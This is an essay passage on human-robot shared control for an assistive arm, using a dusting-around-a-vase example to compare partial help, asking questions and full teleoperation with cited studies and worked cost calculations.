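After 40 answers, TAACo predicted the right response 71% of the time, while a system of explicit rules was right about 46% of the time. Patel and Chernova also sorted the mistakes by their consequences. At the shelf, doing a prohibited task might break the jar, while skipping a task would leave dust. TAACo would have performed a prohibited task 9% of the time, but most of its errors were skipped tasks, where it would have done nothing although the user wanted help or a reminder.

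A 9% rate is still too high for anything irreplaceable. TAACo also failed in ways a user wouldn't expect, for example because the language model incorrectly associated a pot with an open flame. Learned preferences are therefore better suited to ordinary objects than to the vase.

Patel and Chernova asked people to explain their answers, which helps separate mixed motives. One person refused to let the robot turn on the stove because of the fire hazard. Another refused to let it mix cake batter because they were particular about cooking. A safer robot might change the first answer but not the second. When Patel and Chernova trained TAACo without the explanations, its accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.4%, so asking "why?" now and then may avoid the need for many later questions.

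### Doing a different chore instead

A user who accepts imperfect dusting may still object if the robot dusts something else instead. In an online study, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, showed 162 people scenarios in which a robot could not do exactly what the user had asked. In one, the user wanted the kitchen table cleaned, but someone else in the household had told the robot not to touch it. The robot cleaned the counter instead, because it had learned that the user usually cleaned it before dinner. Of the participants who saw this scenario, 37% considered the substitution inappropriate, and some found it unsettling that the robot had learned the routine.

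People approved even less often when the robot did nothing. Across all six scenarios, 24.6% of responses approved of inaction, compared with 47.5% when the robot tried an alternative and briefly named the type of problem. When it fully explained the problem and its solution, approval of the alternatives rose to 76.5%. But the robot that did nothing gave no explanation, so the study can't show how people would have judged a robot that stopped and explained why.

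Lee and colleagues then interviewed 24 people, eight for each of three kinds of risk. In the safety group, five thought the robot should not attempt its own solution, and one of them listed "breaking my favorite vase" among the things a household can't risk. In the group that considered extra work and expense, six wanted the robot to proceed only if the consequences were minor; they would accept badly sorted toys but not spilled groceries.

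If the robot can't dust safely around the vase, it would do better to dust the bare end of the shelf and report what it left undusted than to move on to the coffee table. The user asked for a clean shelf, and this would at least get half of it clean.

### When the vase belongs to someone else

So far we have assumed that the user owns the vase, but it might belong to her sister. In another of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, a user asked the robot to put groceries on a counter that someone else had declared off limits during painting. The robot put them on the table instead, and only 11% considered this inappropriate. People seem willing to let someone else's prohibition limit their request, at least when the alternative is nearly as good.

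That supports giving the owner the final word on the vase. The robot can't infer the sister's tolerance from the user's, given how little Patel and Chernova's participants agreed. But banning robot help may not protect the vase, since the user might then steer the duster past it herself with a shaking hand. The sister should decide whether anyone dusts near it and, if so, which method puts it at less risk.

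An error may also injure other people, such as a child playing under the shelf or a carer reaching past the arm. The user may accept the risk of a falling ornament because the robot saves her effort, but the child doesn't share that benefit. The user's tolerance shouldn't count here, and the robot should wait until the child has moved. Having the user steer instead wouldn't solve the problem, because her steering may be no safer than the robot's, even though Yang and colleagues' participants wanted control when a child's health was at stake.

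Overtrust is harder to detect because an overtrusting user sounds like a tolerant one. When Sheidlower and colleagues' participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. A user might accept help with the vase because she believes the robot fails once in 50 attempts, when it actually fails once in four, so her answer doesn't show that she would accept the real risk. Before relying on her answer, the robot could ask how many failures she expects in 20 attempts and correct her if she is far off.

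### How far to defer to the user

The user has the strongest claim to decide about her belongings and her effort. She knows what the vase means to her and how much an hour of steering hurts, and she has to live with the result. People without disabilities take small risks with their belongings without anyone's permission. Yang and colleagues warn of "robot-mediated paternalism", in which a robot acts for a user's supposed benefit when she may not know or share the aim. They also cite research linking a greater sense of control to better health and well-being in older adults, although the link doesn't prove causation.

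The objections to deferring to the user are mostly that she may choose badly. She may have misread a success rate, kept a default because changing it was tiresome, or agreed when tired to something she would otherwise refuse. These are good reasons to help her choose well, with clearer information or a setting she can revise, but they don't show that a developer would choose better. The developer has never seen the vase and may have their own reasons for refusing, such as avoiding complaints.

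Deferring to the user is hardest when she accepts a serious risk to herself, such as a heavy ornament falling into her lap. If she understands the danger and has no other way to get the shelf clean, refusing would treat her as less able to decide than someone who climbs a ladder to dust. But the robot would be the one moving the ornament, and its estimate of the danger may be based on five trials with a tray. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to refuse only to move the ornament, explain why, and offer to dust the rest of the shelf.

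## Comparing partial help with full teleoperation

The robot then has to weigh its estimated chances of success against how much the user minds a breakage. A simple way is to express both time and breakages in minutes of the user's time and choose the option with the lowest average total.

### The cost of each option in minutes

Let p be the chance that the robot's help suits both the job and what the user wants. Let L be the loss, in minutes of the user's time, from knocking an object over. For a paperback, L might be 5, the time it takes to steer the arm down and pick the book up. For the vase, L might be 300, if the user would give five hours to have it back in one piece.

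The table uses invented numbers, because nobody has measured these things for dusting.

| Option | Time | Chance of a knock |
|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | 10 minutes | 4% |
| Strong help that fits | 6 minutes | 3% |
| Strong help that doesn't fit | 14 minutes | 15% |
| Weak help that fits | 8.5 minutes | 3.5% |
| Weak help that doesn't fit | 11 minutes | 6% |

The expected cost of an option is its time plus the chance of a knock multiplied by L. For the two kinds of help, p determines how much each case counts:

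teleoperation = 10 + 0.04L

strong help = p × (6 + 0.03L) + (1 − p) × (14 + 0.15L)

weak help = p × (8.5 + 0.035L) + (1 − p) × (11 + 0.06L)

Multiplied out, the cost of strong help is 14 + 0.15L − p × (8 + 0.12L). This is less than 10 + 0.04L when:

p > (4 + 0.11L) / (8 + 0.12L)

For paperbacks (L = 5) the bar is 0.53, and for the vase (L = 300) it is 0.84. The same steps for weak help give p > (1 + 0.02L) / (2.5 + 0.025L), which puts the bar at 0.42 for paperbacks and 0.70 for the vase. For a user who weighs the loss of the vase three times as heavily, L is 900 and the bar for strong help rises to 0.89.

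Strong help can beat teleoperation and still cost more than weak help, so the robot has to compare all three.

| Object | Teleoperation is best | Weak help is best | Strong help is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperbacks (L = 5) | p below 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.58 | above 0.58 |
| Vase (L = 300) | p below 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.88 | above 0.88 |
| Vase, less tolerant user (L = 900) | p below 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.92 | above 0.92 |

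With p at 0.6, the robot should give strong help at the paperbacks and leave the steering to the user at the vase.

The probability of fitting that strong help needs to beat teleoperation on average depends on how much time the user could save or lose. For the vase, teleoperation takes 22 minutes on average, while strong help takes 15 if it fits and 59 if it doesn't. The user risks losing 37 minutes to save 7, so the probability that strong help fits must be above 37 / (37 + 7), or about 0.84. For the paperbacks, she risks losing about 4.5 minutes to save about 4, so a probability slightly above one half is enough.

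As L grows, the bar for strong help approaches 0.92 rather than 1, because the user may also knock the vase over when she steers alone. But this result depends on a small, invented difference between a 3% chance of a knock with strong help that fits and a 4% chance without help. If the 3% were 5%, no value of p would justify strong help once L reached 400.

The calculation also leaves out any desire to stay in control for its own sake. If giving up control bothered the user as much as five extra minutes of work, she should refuse strong help even for the paperbacks with p at 1, because perfect help would save her only about four minutes.

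### What a question is worth

The robot can also try to find out more before it chooses. Suppose p is 0.7 at the vase, and the choice is between strong help and teleoperation. Strong help costs 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 59 = 28.2 minutes on average, so the user should steer, at a cost of 22. Now suppose a half-minute question would settle whether the help fits. If it does, the robot gives strong help, and if it doesn't, the user steers:

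0.5 + 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 22 = 17.6 minutes

Asking the question saves 4.4 minutes, and it would be worth asking even if it took nearly five minutes. Asking is better than both alternatives when p is between about 0.07 and 0.99. For the paperbacks, the range is narrower, from 0.12 to 0.89, because a mistake with them wastes less time.

This assumes that the user's answer is always right. If it were right only 80% of the time, whether or not the help suited the task, the task would take 20.8 minutes on average. At 70% it would take 22.4 minutes, and she would do better to start steering immediately. Asking a question for each of a dozen ornaments would also take six minutes, which is more than a perfect answer could save.

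The user also can't answer some questions. She can tell the robot whether she wants the front of the shelf dusted, but she may not know whether its arm can sweep evenly. They would both learn more from a trial stroke over bare wood.

### Acting, asking and declining

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) made the same kind of comparison for office software. His program, LookOut, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment. It could then open her calendar, ask her first, or do nothing.

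Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wants the service. The expected value of acting rises with the probability that she wants it, and above some threshold it exceeds the expected value of doing nothing. Asking is a third option. If the user doesn't want the service, a question usually annoys her less than an unwanted action would, but if she does want it, asking is worth less than acting. There are then two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. For the half-minute question at the vase, they are the 0.07 and 0.99 above.

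Users of LookOut could change the values of the outcomes or set the two thresholds themselves. At the shelf, setting a threshold would be easier than deciding how many minutes a vase is worth, but Horvitz points out that any threshold implies a set of values. With the invented numbers, a user who tells the robot to give strong help only if it is 85% sure implicitly values the vase at 350 minutes, and if she asks for 90%, she values it at 1,600. Few people would guess that five percentage points change the value so much, so the robot could show her what her setting implies.

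Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is uncertain. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. With the vase, weak help serves the same purpose when p is between 0.70 and 0.88. But a user could close an unwanted calendar in a second, and none of LookOut's mistakes were as serious as breaking an heirloom.

A related rule comes from machines that read printed characters, which can leave a smudged letter to a person instead of classifying it. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) chooses decisions that minimise expected risk, using preset weights for their consequences. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best trade-off between errors and refusals. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui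 and colleagues, 2020) states Chow's rule in its usual modern form. If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c for declining, the machine should decline when its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less.

The vase example takes this form after a change of scale. Subtracting 15 minutes from each loss and dividing by 44 gives a loss of 0 for strong help that fits, 1 for strong help that doesn't fit, and 7/44, or 0.16, for handing over to the user. Chow's rule then gives a bar of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, the same as before.

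*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the penalty for declining can vary from case to case. Suppose the user is tired and needs 15 minutes to steer instead of 10. The penalty is then 12/44, or 0.27, and the confidence threshold falls to 0.73. A robot that assigns no penalty to handing over will do it too often, especially to the people who find steering hardest.

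### How recent systems make the choice

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that chooses between acting, asking a question and requesting a physical correction:

1. The policy proposes ten sequences of movements, and a second model predicts what the cameras would see after each.
2. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words. The system merges descriptions that mean the same and adds the option "none of the above".
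3. The model lists what the user might have meant and estimates how probable it is that each option is right.
4. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. If that leaves a single movement, the robot carries it out. If it leaves several options, the robot asks the user which one she wants. If it leaves only "none of the above", a person has to steer, and the robot learns from the correction.

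The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, each with a starting scene. For each case, they recorded the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option. They wanted the system to keep all the correct options at least 85% of the time. With 80 cases, the method's formula sets the cut-off so that 69 of them would have passed.

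Yuan and colleagues tested the system on placing a cup in one of two bins and inserting a block into one of two holes. With the system, a person had to intervene for 6% of the robot's steps on average in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. The figures for the block task were 5%, 6% and 26%.

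The "none of the above" option suits dusting because it lets the system register when none of the ten proposed movements would clean the shelf, instead of picking the least bad grasp. But the 85% guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the 80 old ones and the descriptions of the predicted outcomes are accurate. Dusting breaks the first condition and may well break the second, because the model that predicts outcomes may not have been trained on any sweeping movements.

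The guarantee also doesn't depend on L, so it is 85% for both the paperbacks and the vase. A developer could set it to 99% near the vase, but that would require at least 99 past cases. It would also lower the cut-off, so more options would pass and the robot would ask more questions.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, come closer to comparing both sides. A four-legged robot explored an area on its own while a person supervised it remotely and checked photographs at the same time. The software learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after the person stepped in. Training on 134 simulated missions, with rewards for progress and penalties for useless alerts, taught it when to alert the person.

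Twenty people supervised the real robot for ten minutes under each of three conditions. The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

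In a simulation, Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 moments twice, once with a human intervention and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the intervention. A developer could similarly simulate the same shelf stroke with and without the robot's help. That would compare partial help with full teleoperation directly, which a success rate for the robot alone can't do.

The assistive arm starts with the user in control, whereas Jiang and colleagues' robot worked alone by default and had to decide when to involve a person. Its rewards measured progress and had no term for damage. At the shelf, a system trained this way would learn to clean quickly, with no incentive to slow down near the vase.

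Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, divide a job between person and robot one step at a time. Their system, MICoBot, compares two costs:

robot's cost = expected time, with a failure counted as the full time limit

person's cost = effort weight × expected time / chance that the person agrees to help

Suppose the next step is to fetch the duster. The robot needs 40 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time. A failure counts as the 120-second limit, so its expected time is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 120 = 56 seconds. A carer could fetch it in 20 seconds. If her effort counts double and there is an even chance that she agrees, her weighted time is 2 × 20 / 0.5 = 80 seconds, so the robot fetches the duster itself. If she has just offered to help, her weighted time drops to about 40 seconds, so the robot asks her.

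Eighteen people worked with MICoBot on jobs such as packing a gift box. They finished the whole job in 78% of trials, compared with 28% when a language model divided the steps. Part of the gain came from extra human work, since people did about 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the language model. But MICoBot also did better than a calculated baseline in which people did the same share of the steps, assigned at random.

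For the shelf, MICoBot's weak point is how it counts failure. Its formula would assign 120 seconds to a robot that can't dust at all and at least 1,200 to a user who needs ten minutes to steer, so it would give the dusting to the robot unless the developer set a much longer time limit. It would also count a smashed vase as no worse than a missed grasp. Yu and colleagues also assume that a willing person can do every step perfectly, which is far from true of someone steering a robot arm with a wheelchair joystick.

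MICoBot treats the user's requests as constraints, so she could tell it to leave the vase to her. If it finds no plan that meets every constraint, it drops the most recent constraint and explains why. That is sensible when she has asked for something the robot can't do, but it should never drop an order to stay away from the vase.

### When p is a guess

All these comparisons need good estimates, and the robot's estimates are worst for unfamiliar tasks. Suppose the developers use the arm's earlier record of wiping a tray, three successes in five, as a stand-in for p. At the paperback shelf, the observed rate of 0.6 favours strong help. But the plausible range for p is 0.23 to 0.88, and any of the three options could be best there, depending on where p falls in that range.

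Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are exactly right. If the probabilities are too high for one class and too low for another, a single threshold can't correct both errors. They propose a separate threshold for each class. On images of farmland, separate thresholds gave more accurate classification than Chow's rule at every rate of refusal they plotted, up to 20%. However, they set the thresholds on the same pixels that they used for the comparison, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. A robot could similarly use a higher threshold for wiping than for grasping if it tended to overestimate its chance of wiping successfully. To set those thresholds, its developers would need a record of past attempts, which they don't have for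 a new task.

In *From the casino to the jungle*, Hansson (2009) objects more broadly to treating real decisions as if they had known odds, like bets at a roulette table, which he calls the "tuxedo fallacy". *Risk and uncertainty* counters that the line between known and unknown probabilities is much less clear than people suppose. The tray trials seem to support that view, since they don't give the odds for dusting but do make a p of 0.99 hard to believe.

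A cautious robot could use the low end of the range instead of the middle. With p at 0.23, it would hand over at both shelves. At the vase, it would need nine flawless trials in a row before it offered weak help, and 21 before strong help beat teleoperation. Jiang and colleagues' training method is similarly cautious because it lowers the estimated value of choices that rarely appear in the recordings. But a robot that always hands over never builds up a record. The paperback shelf is a good place to start one, because mistakes there do little damage.

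Being cautious only about the robot's help can also mislead, so a robot that makes pessimistic assumptions about its help should be equally pessimistic about the user's steering. Suppose the user's hands shake and she knocks something over on 8% of shelves instead of 4%. At the vase, steering would then use 34 minutes of her time on average, while weak help would use 29 even when it didn't fit. This exaggerates the difference, because her tremor would probably make weak help worse too.

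Another reply is to check whether the choice stays the same under other plausible numbers. With p at 0.7, strong help is best for any object worth less than about 36 minutes, weak help is best up to 300 minutes, and teleoperation is best beyond that. The user therefore doesn't need an exact value for a mug, only to know that she wouldn't spend half an hour to save it. An exact p is also unnecessary because, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, only the side of the threshold it falls on matters. If the threshold is 0.84, the choice is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

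If the choice does change within the plausible range, weak help is a smaller gamble than strong help. At the vase, weak help takes between 19 and 29 minutes, depending on whether it fits, while strong help takes between 15 and 59. Teleoperation takes 22 minutes whatever p is, so it suits a user who does not want to gamble on the robot. However, this check can only vary the numbers that someone thought to include. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, notes that a probability always refers to a specified kind of event. The table includes knocked-over objects, but not a duster handle that scratches a picture frame or an arm that traps the user's fingers.

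### Harm too rare to average

An average can also hide a rare but grave harm. At the paperbacks, with p at 0.9, strong help saves about 3.2 minutes. Suppose it also has a 1 in 5,000 chance of seriously injuring the user, compared with 1 in 50,000 when she steers. If an injury counts as 10,000 minutes, about a week, the extra danger adds only 1.8 minutes to the average, and strong help is still better. If an injury counts as 100,000 minutes, the extra danger adds 18 minutes, and strong help is much worse. The decision then depends on how many minutes an injury counts as, and nobody could defend a specific number.

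The developer can avoid weighing injury risk against time saved by ruling out dangerous options before comparing the rest. For example, the robot might refuse any help with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury, however much time it would save. Strong help would then be ruled out under either weighting.

But someone still has to choose the limit. A limit of zero would rule out everything, including teleoperation. Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows about a 5% chance of injury over ten years of weekly dusting. Showing that a robot meets such a limit is also very hard. The method used for the tray trials would require more than 38,000 sessions without an injury.

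In 2009, Hansson proposed relying on traditional engineering practices, such as safety factors and multiple barriers, which still protect people when the estimated probabilities are wrong. At the shelf, a slow arm, a force limit and a stop button within reach would do this.

It may also help to move the vase. If a carer takes two minutes to lift it down and put it back, only paperbacks remain on the shelf. With p at 0.7, strong help then averages about 10.7 minutes, including the carer's two. That is less than half the average for steering past the vase, and also less than the average with the half-minute question. The robot could lift the vase itself, since it was trained to pick things up. But if it drops one vase in 50, lifting the vase down and putting it back adds 12 minutes to the average, and the user would do better to leave the vase where it is and steer.

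### The patient monitor

The same rule supports Matsumoto and Riek's view that the robot should probably not try to read the unfamiliar patient monitor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correct reading saves the health worker half a minute. A wrong reading has a 1 in 10 chance of causing harm equivalent to losing 10,000 minutes, for an average loss of 1,000 minutes. The robot should read the monitor only if p is above 1,000 / 1,000.5, or 0.9995. It would need about 7,700 correct readings in a row before the low end of the plausible range for p reached that level.

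Asking the health worker to check the reading gains little here, because she would have to look at the monitor, which is the whole task. The robot can still do a smaller task correctly by pointing its camera at the screen and zooming in until she can read the numbers herself.

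## Handing back control and learning from the user

If the comparison favours full teleoperation, the robot still has to hand over control safely. It should do this before the arm moves, while the duster is still on the table, so nothing can fall and the user can decide whether she feels up to steering today. A robot that checks the request first can hand over then, but one that recognises dusting only from her steering has to hand over partway through the task.

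By then the arm needs a stable position, with the duster clear of the ornaments and nothing about to fall. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Stop the arm and leave the gripper as it is. If it is holding the vase, it must not let go until the user commands it to.
2. If the duster is between ornaments, offer to back it out the way it came in.
3. Give a short message about what has changed, such as: "I've stopped steering. I'm still keeping the duster level, and I'll stop it 5 centimetres from the vase."
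4. Wait until the user lets the joystick return to the centre, then follow her commands.

The message matters because people step in whether or not the robot is ready for them. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway. People physically helped it after 44% of its errors, for example by fetching a cup for the machine. The robot couldn't recognise this help, and some of it caused new errors without the helpers realising.

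### Stopping, fading or keeping some help

The robot can drop α to 0 at once, lower it gradually, or stop the arm completely and restart it under the user's control. Which works best depends on whether the user is already resisting the robot's help.

Suppose α is 0.6 and the robot is wrongly commanding 10 centimetres per second towards a mug 6 centimetres away. One user hasn't noticed and is sweeping along the shelf, while another is pushing away from the mug at 15 centimetres per second, which cancels the robot's command. The table shows how far the duster then moves towards or away from the mug if a fade takes two seconds and the second user needs one second to stop pushing.

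| Method | User hasn't noticed | User is pushing back |
|---|---|---|
| α drops to 0 at once | No further drift | 15 cm away from the mug |
| α fades to 0 over two seconds | 6 cm towards the mug | 3.75 cm away from the mug |
| Arm stops until the joystick is centred | Less than 1 cm towards the mug | Almost none |

If the robot's assistance drops abruptly, the user's correction makes the arm lurch, which could sweep something off the front of the shelf. Fading the assistance out softens the lurch, but the robot keeps pushing, here just far enough to hit the mug. Stopping the arm avoids both problems but adds a pause and one more joystick movement.

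These figures come from the blending formula, not from an experiment, and the one second is a guess. Someone with slow hand movements might need two seconds, and the abrupt drop would then move the duster 30 centimetres. The stopping robot in the flower-watering study kept control of the cup's path, so that study doesn't show how well people cope when they suddenly have to steer a whole arm.

Whichever method it uses, the robot can keep giving help that doesn't depend on knowing the user's goal, such as holding the duster level or stopping short of the vase. If it stopped this help when it stopped steering, the user would have to control direction and tilt and watch for collisions all at once. This is still a weak form of partial help, so a user who wants full teleoperation should be able to turn it off, except where it protects someone else's safety.

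### Opposing commands and falling confidence

A user steering against the robot's help is the most direct sign that the help has gone wrong. Software can measure this with the cosine of the angle between the user's command and the robot's, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

This sign can come late. Suppose the user is sweeping a duster along the shelf towards a mug that stands 20 centimetres further on and 6 centimetres back, and the robot predicts that she is reaching for the mug. The cosine of the angle between her motion and the direction to the mug is 0.96, so her commands seem to agree with the robot's. The cosine falls to 0 when the duster is level with the mug and reaches −0.64 only when it is 5 centimetres past. A robot that responded only to opposing commands would not react until the duster had passed the mug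 or hit it.

A very sensitive rule has the opposite problem, because a tremor or a small correction can also point the wrong way for a moment. Averaging the user's commands over about a second would filter out some of these movements but add delay.

A robot can hand back control when its confidence falls, before the user has to work against the arm, but its confidence may not fall in time. The software agent that ran past the coin became uncertain only at the far wall. A single threshold can also make the help switch on and off repeatedly. If the robot helps above 80% and its confidence hovers between 79% and 81%, the arm keeps changing how it responds to the joystick. A developer could avoid this by starting help at 80% and withdrawing it only below, say, 60%.

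### What a user's reaction reveals

People also react to errors with their faces, voices and bodies, often without meaning to tell the robot anything. Stiber and colleagues ran their coffee robot for about three weeks, six hours a day, with no experimenter present, and recorded 39 complete interactions with 49 people. They programmed the robot to make four errors at random, such as forgetting the capsule, and it also made unplanned ones. People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors.

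On average, people first reacted 18.81 seconds after the error became recognisable. The delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds, so at least one must have been well over a minute. People were free to look at their phones or walk away while the coffee brewed, as they would be at home.

Two researchers identified the reactions by watching the recordings, and many of the same signals appeared when nothing was wrong. So the 97.67% also doesn't show that a robot could detect nearly every error this way.

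| Signal | Share of errors that drew it | Share of interactions with it outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

A smile alone is therefore useless as a trigger. A grimace is a good sign of an error, but relying on it would miss about four in five errors. Physical help is both common and specific, but a user who needs a robot arm to reach the shelf may be unable to give it. People alone with the robot volunteered useful information about only 15% of errors, compared with 96% in groups. The user of an assistive arm may well be alone, so the robot can't rely on her to think aloud.

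*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a system that acts on such signals. It uses cameras to track small movements of the user's face and a language model to interpret what they say. If more than half of a four-second window looks like a reaction, and the robot has moved within the last three seconds, the robot pauses and asks a neutral yes-or-no question, such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the user sees no error, the system becomes less sensitive for a while.

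In the study, 28 people built a small bench with a robot and then directed it as it packed office supplies and food. Half used a system that detected errors from their reactions, and half used one that relied on them to report errors. The face model was trained on data from an assembly task but not from packing. On the packing task, the reaction-based system caught all the errors that participants noticed, after 4.78 seconds on average. The reporting system caught 91.7% of them, after 6.74 seconds.

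Face tracking may not fully explain the faster detection. Within the reaction-based system, detecting an error took 5.44 seconds from a person's reaction and 4.04 seconds from a person's report, a difference that was not statistically significant. People reported errors sooner to a robot that sometimes asked how things were going. Stiber and colleagues also had to adapt the language model's instructions to each task, so only the face model was used for packing without any task-specific preparation.

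The most useful feature for a handover may be that the robot pauses before it asks, so a false alarm delays the task by a few seconds and a real error gets no worse while the user answers. One participant had not planned to report an error because they doubted that the robot could fix it, and another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong. A question makes it easier for such users to stop the help. Nine participants also wanted the robot to act less on its own initiative when the stakes were high, or when the task was complex or naturally involved the user.

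### Why a reaction can't save the vase

The time an object takes to fall, ignoring air resistance, is:

fall time = √(2 × height / 9.8), with the height in metres and the time in seconds

A vase that falls from a shelf 1.5 metres high hits the floor in about 0.55 seconds, so it would break before the robot asked whether everything was going to plan. Detection took nearly nine times as long in the packing study, and the average first reaction to the coffee robot took 34 times as long.

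Even a user who spots the danger before anything falls will react too slowly. With α at 0.3, the duster would drift about 14 centimetres in 4.78 seconds, more than twice the distance to the mug. The minimum distance around the vase therefore has to work without input from the user.

Reactions are better suited to errors that build up. In the hallway, the coffee robot once dropped a capsule, moved as if to insert it, closed the machine and brewed plain hot water. Of the errors that it didn't correct immediately, 64% drew further reactions as their effects spread. If each stroke of the duster pushes a photo frame a little closer to the edge, a robot that responds to a grimace at the first stroke could still prevent the fall.

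### A system that leaves control with the user by default

Instead of helping until something goes wrong, a robot can leave the user in control until it has good reason to help. Fu, Xu and colleagues took this approach in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, published in September 2026. Their system has no fixed list of goals. It keeps a changing set of guesses about what the user wants, in four steps:

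1. A language model receives a text description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals. It proposes goals, each made up of an action and an object, such as opening an oven.
2. The system groups proposals that mean the same. It goes on collecting them until 1 minus the share of goals proposed only once reaches 0.95. It then drops those one-off goals and gives each remaining goal a starting probability based on how often the model proposed it.
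3. As the user steers, goals whose movements match her commands become more probable.
4. If one goal passes 80%, the robot starts to help with it. If her commands point away from the movements for every goal, it gives no help.

Suppose the user is holding the duster in the robot's gripper and the robot already has some code for dusting. Out of 20 proposals, 12 are to dust the shelf, 7 are to put the duster away and 1 is to move the vase. The share of one-off goals is 1/20, so the system stops collecting and drops the vase. Dusting starts at 12/19, or 63%. The system then multiplies each probability by:

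exp(β × (cosine + 1))

and rescales them to add up to 1. The constant β sets how quickly beliefs change. If the user sweeps exactly as the dusting code would, and at right angles to the path for putting the duster away, one update with β at 1 raises dusting to 82%. The robot can now help. Fu and colleagues cap every probability at 95% so that the system never becomes too sure of one goal to change its mind.

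Even then, α rises only from 0 to 0.1. Fu and colleagues keep it this low so that the user can always override the robot, and they leave the gripper entirely to her. In the mug example, she could cancel a wrong command by pushing at 1.1 centimetres per second, but would need 15 centimetres per second if α were 0.6. The low setting also limits the damage from code that a language model wrote and nobody has tested on this shelf.

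That code improves with use. The robot records the path the user steers during a task, reduces it to a few waypoints, and gives these to the language model as an example for writing or correcting that task's code. The code takes the positions of objects as inputs, so it can adjust if, for example, a vase has moved.

Twelve people from a university campus, with an average age of 22 and no reported disabilities, steered a robot arm with a joystick through tasks in three scenes. They used the new system, two other assistance systems (SAPS and CASPER) and plain teleoperation in varying order, with 90 seconds for each task. Fu and colleagues prepared the three assistance systems for the first two scenes, with ready-made skills or extra training, but not for the third. SAPS also had an advantage because users told it their goal aloud.

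In the prepared scenes, the new system succeeded more often and took less total time than SAPS and CASPER. In the unfamiliar scene, people had to steer the whole first run because the robot had no skills for it. By the third run, every attempt succeeded and people steered less. SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time. CASPER, which could not learn new skills, took longer than in the prepared scenes.

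People steered less with the new system than with plain teleoperation, but success and total time were similar. Eleven of the 12 participants still preferred the new system, and the other preferred teleoperation. Eight ranked SAPS last. Participants complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER kept interrupting them with wrong guesses.

The results on the unfamiliar scene need some caution because people repeated it three times with the new system only, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Ornaments on an ordinary shelf would also not have the markers that made these objects easy for the robot to identify. The robot's fallback for a task without code is awkward for dusting, because it compares the user's steering with a straight line to the object, and a duster already at the shelf has no clear line to follow.

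### What steering now can buy later

A robot can learn from a session of full teleoperation if it records the session. Users of SARI steered less once it had learned from their repetitions. Steering the robot fully takes more effort than using the best help available today, but it improves the help in every later session.

With the invented numbers for the paperbacks and p at 0.6, strong help takes 9.6 minutes on average and steering takes 10.2, so three steered sessions would add less than two minutes in total. If the recordings from those sessions raised p to 0.9, strong help would take 7.0 minutes, and the first session with it would save more time than the steering had added. At the vase, with p at 0.6, the user should steer anyway, so collecting the recordings adds no time. Raising p to 0.9 there would cut the average from 22 minutes to 19.4.

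Nobody has measured how far a few recordings would raise p for dusting. The robot may also learn things the user didn't mean to teach it, such as a detour she made because her hand slipped. The calculation also includes only time, and if steering hurts, she may not manage three sessions with a joystick.

In a press release, Embodied AI (2026) claims that its factory robot AIR starts every job under a human operator's control and typically learns to do it alone within a month, after which the operator stays available for anything the robot hasn't seen. But a factory job repeats all day, while someone who dusts once a week would give her robot only four or five lessons in that month.

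### When the user cannot steer

Handing back control works only if the user can take over. She may be too tired, have lost her grip on the joystick, or never have been able to steer well enough to pass a duster between ornaments. In these cases, a robot that only set α to 0 would leave the arm stuck in mid-air.

The user and the developers should therefore agree on a fallback before the robot starts. The safest is usually for the robot to hold still and wait, or to put the duster down first if it can do that reliably. A carer could then finish the shelf, or the user could return to it after a rest. Leaving half the shelf dusty does little harm, but if the arm stops with a spoon at her mouth or its gripper around her wrist, someone needs to be able to free her quickly.

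A remote operator is another possibility. The Robot Report suggests selling 1X's NEO mainly as a way for people to work remotely in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities. As of late 2026, 1X's *NEO* page describes a more limited arrangement, in which the robot works autonomously by default and 1X's experts are available only by appointment. The robot is meant to learn from each session they guide. Owners can also pilot NEO with the mobile app and a virtual-reality headset, though someone who struggles with a joystick may find a headset no easier.

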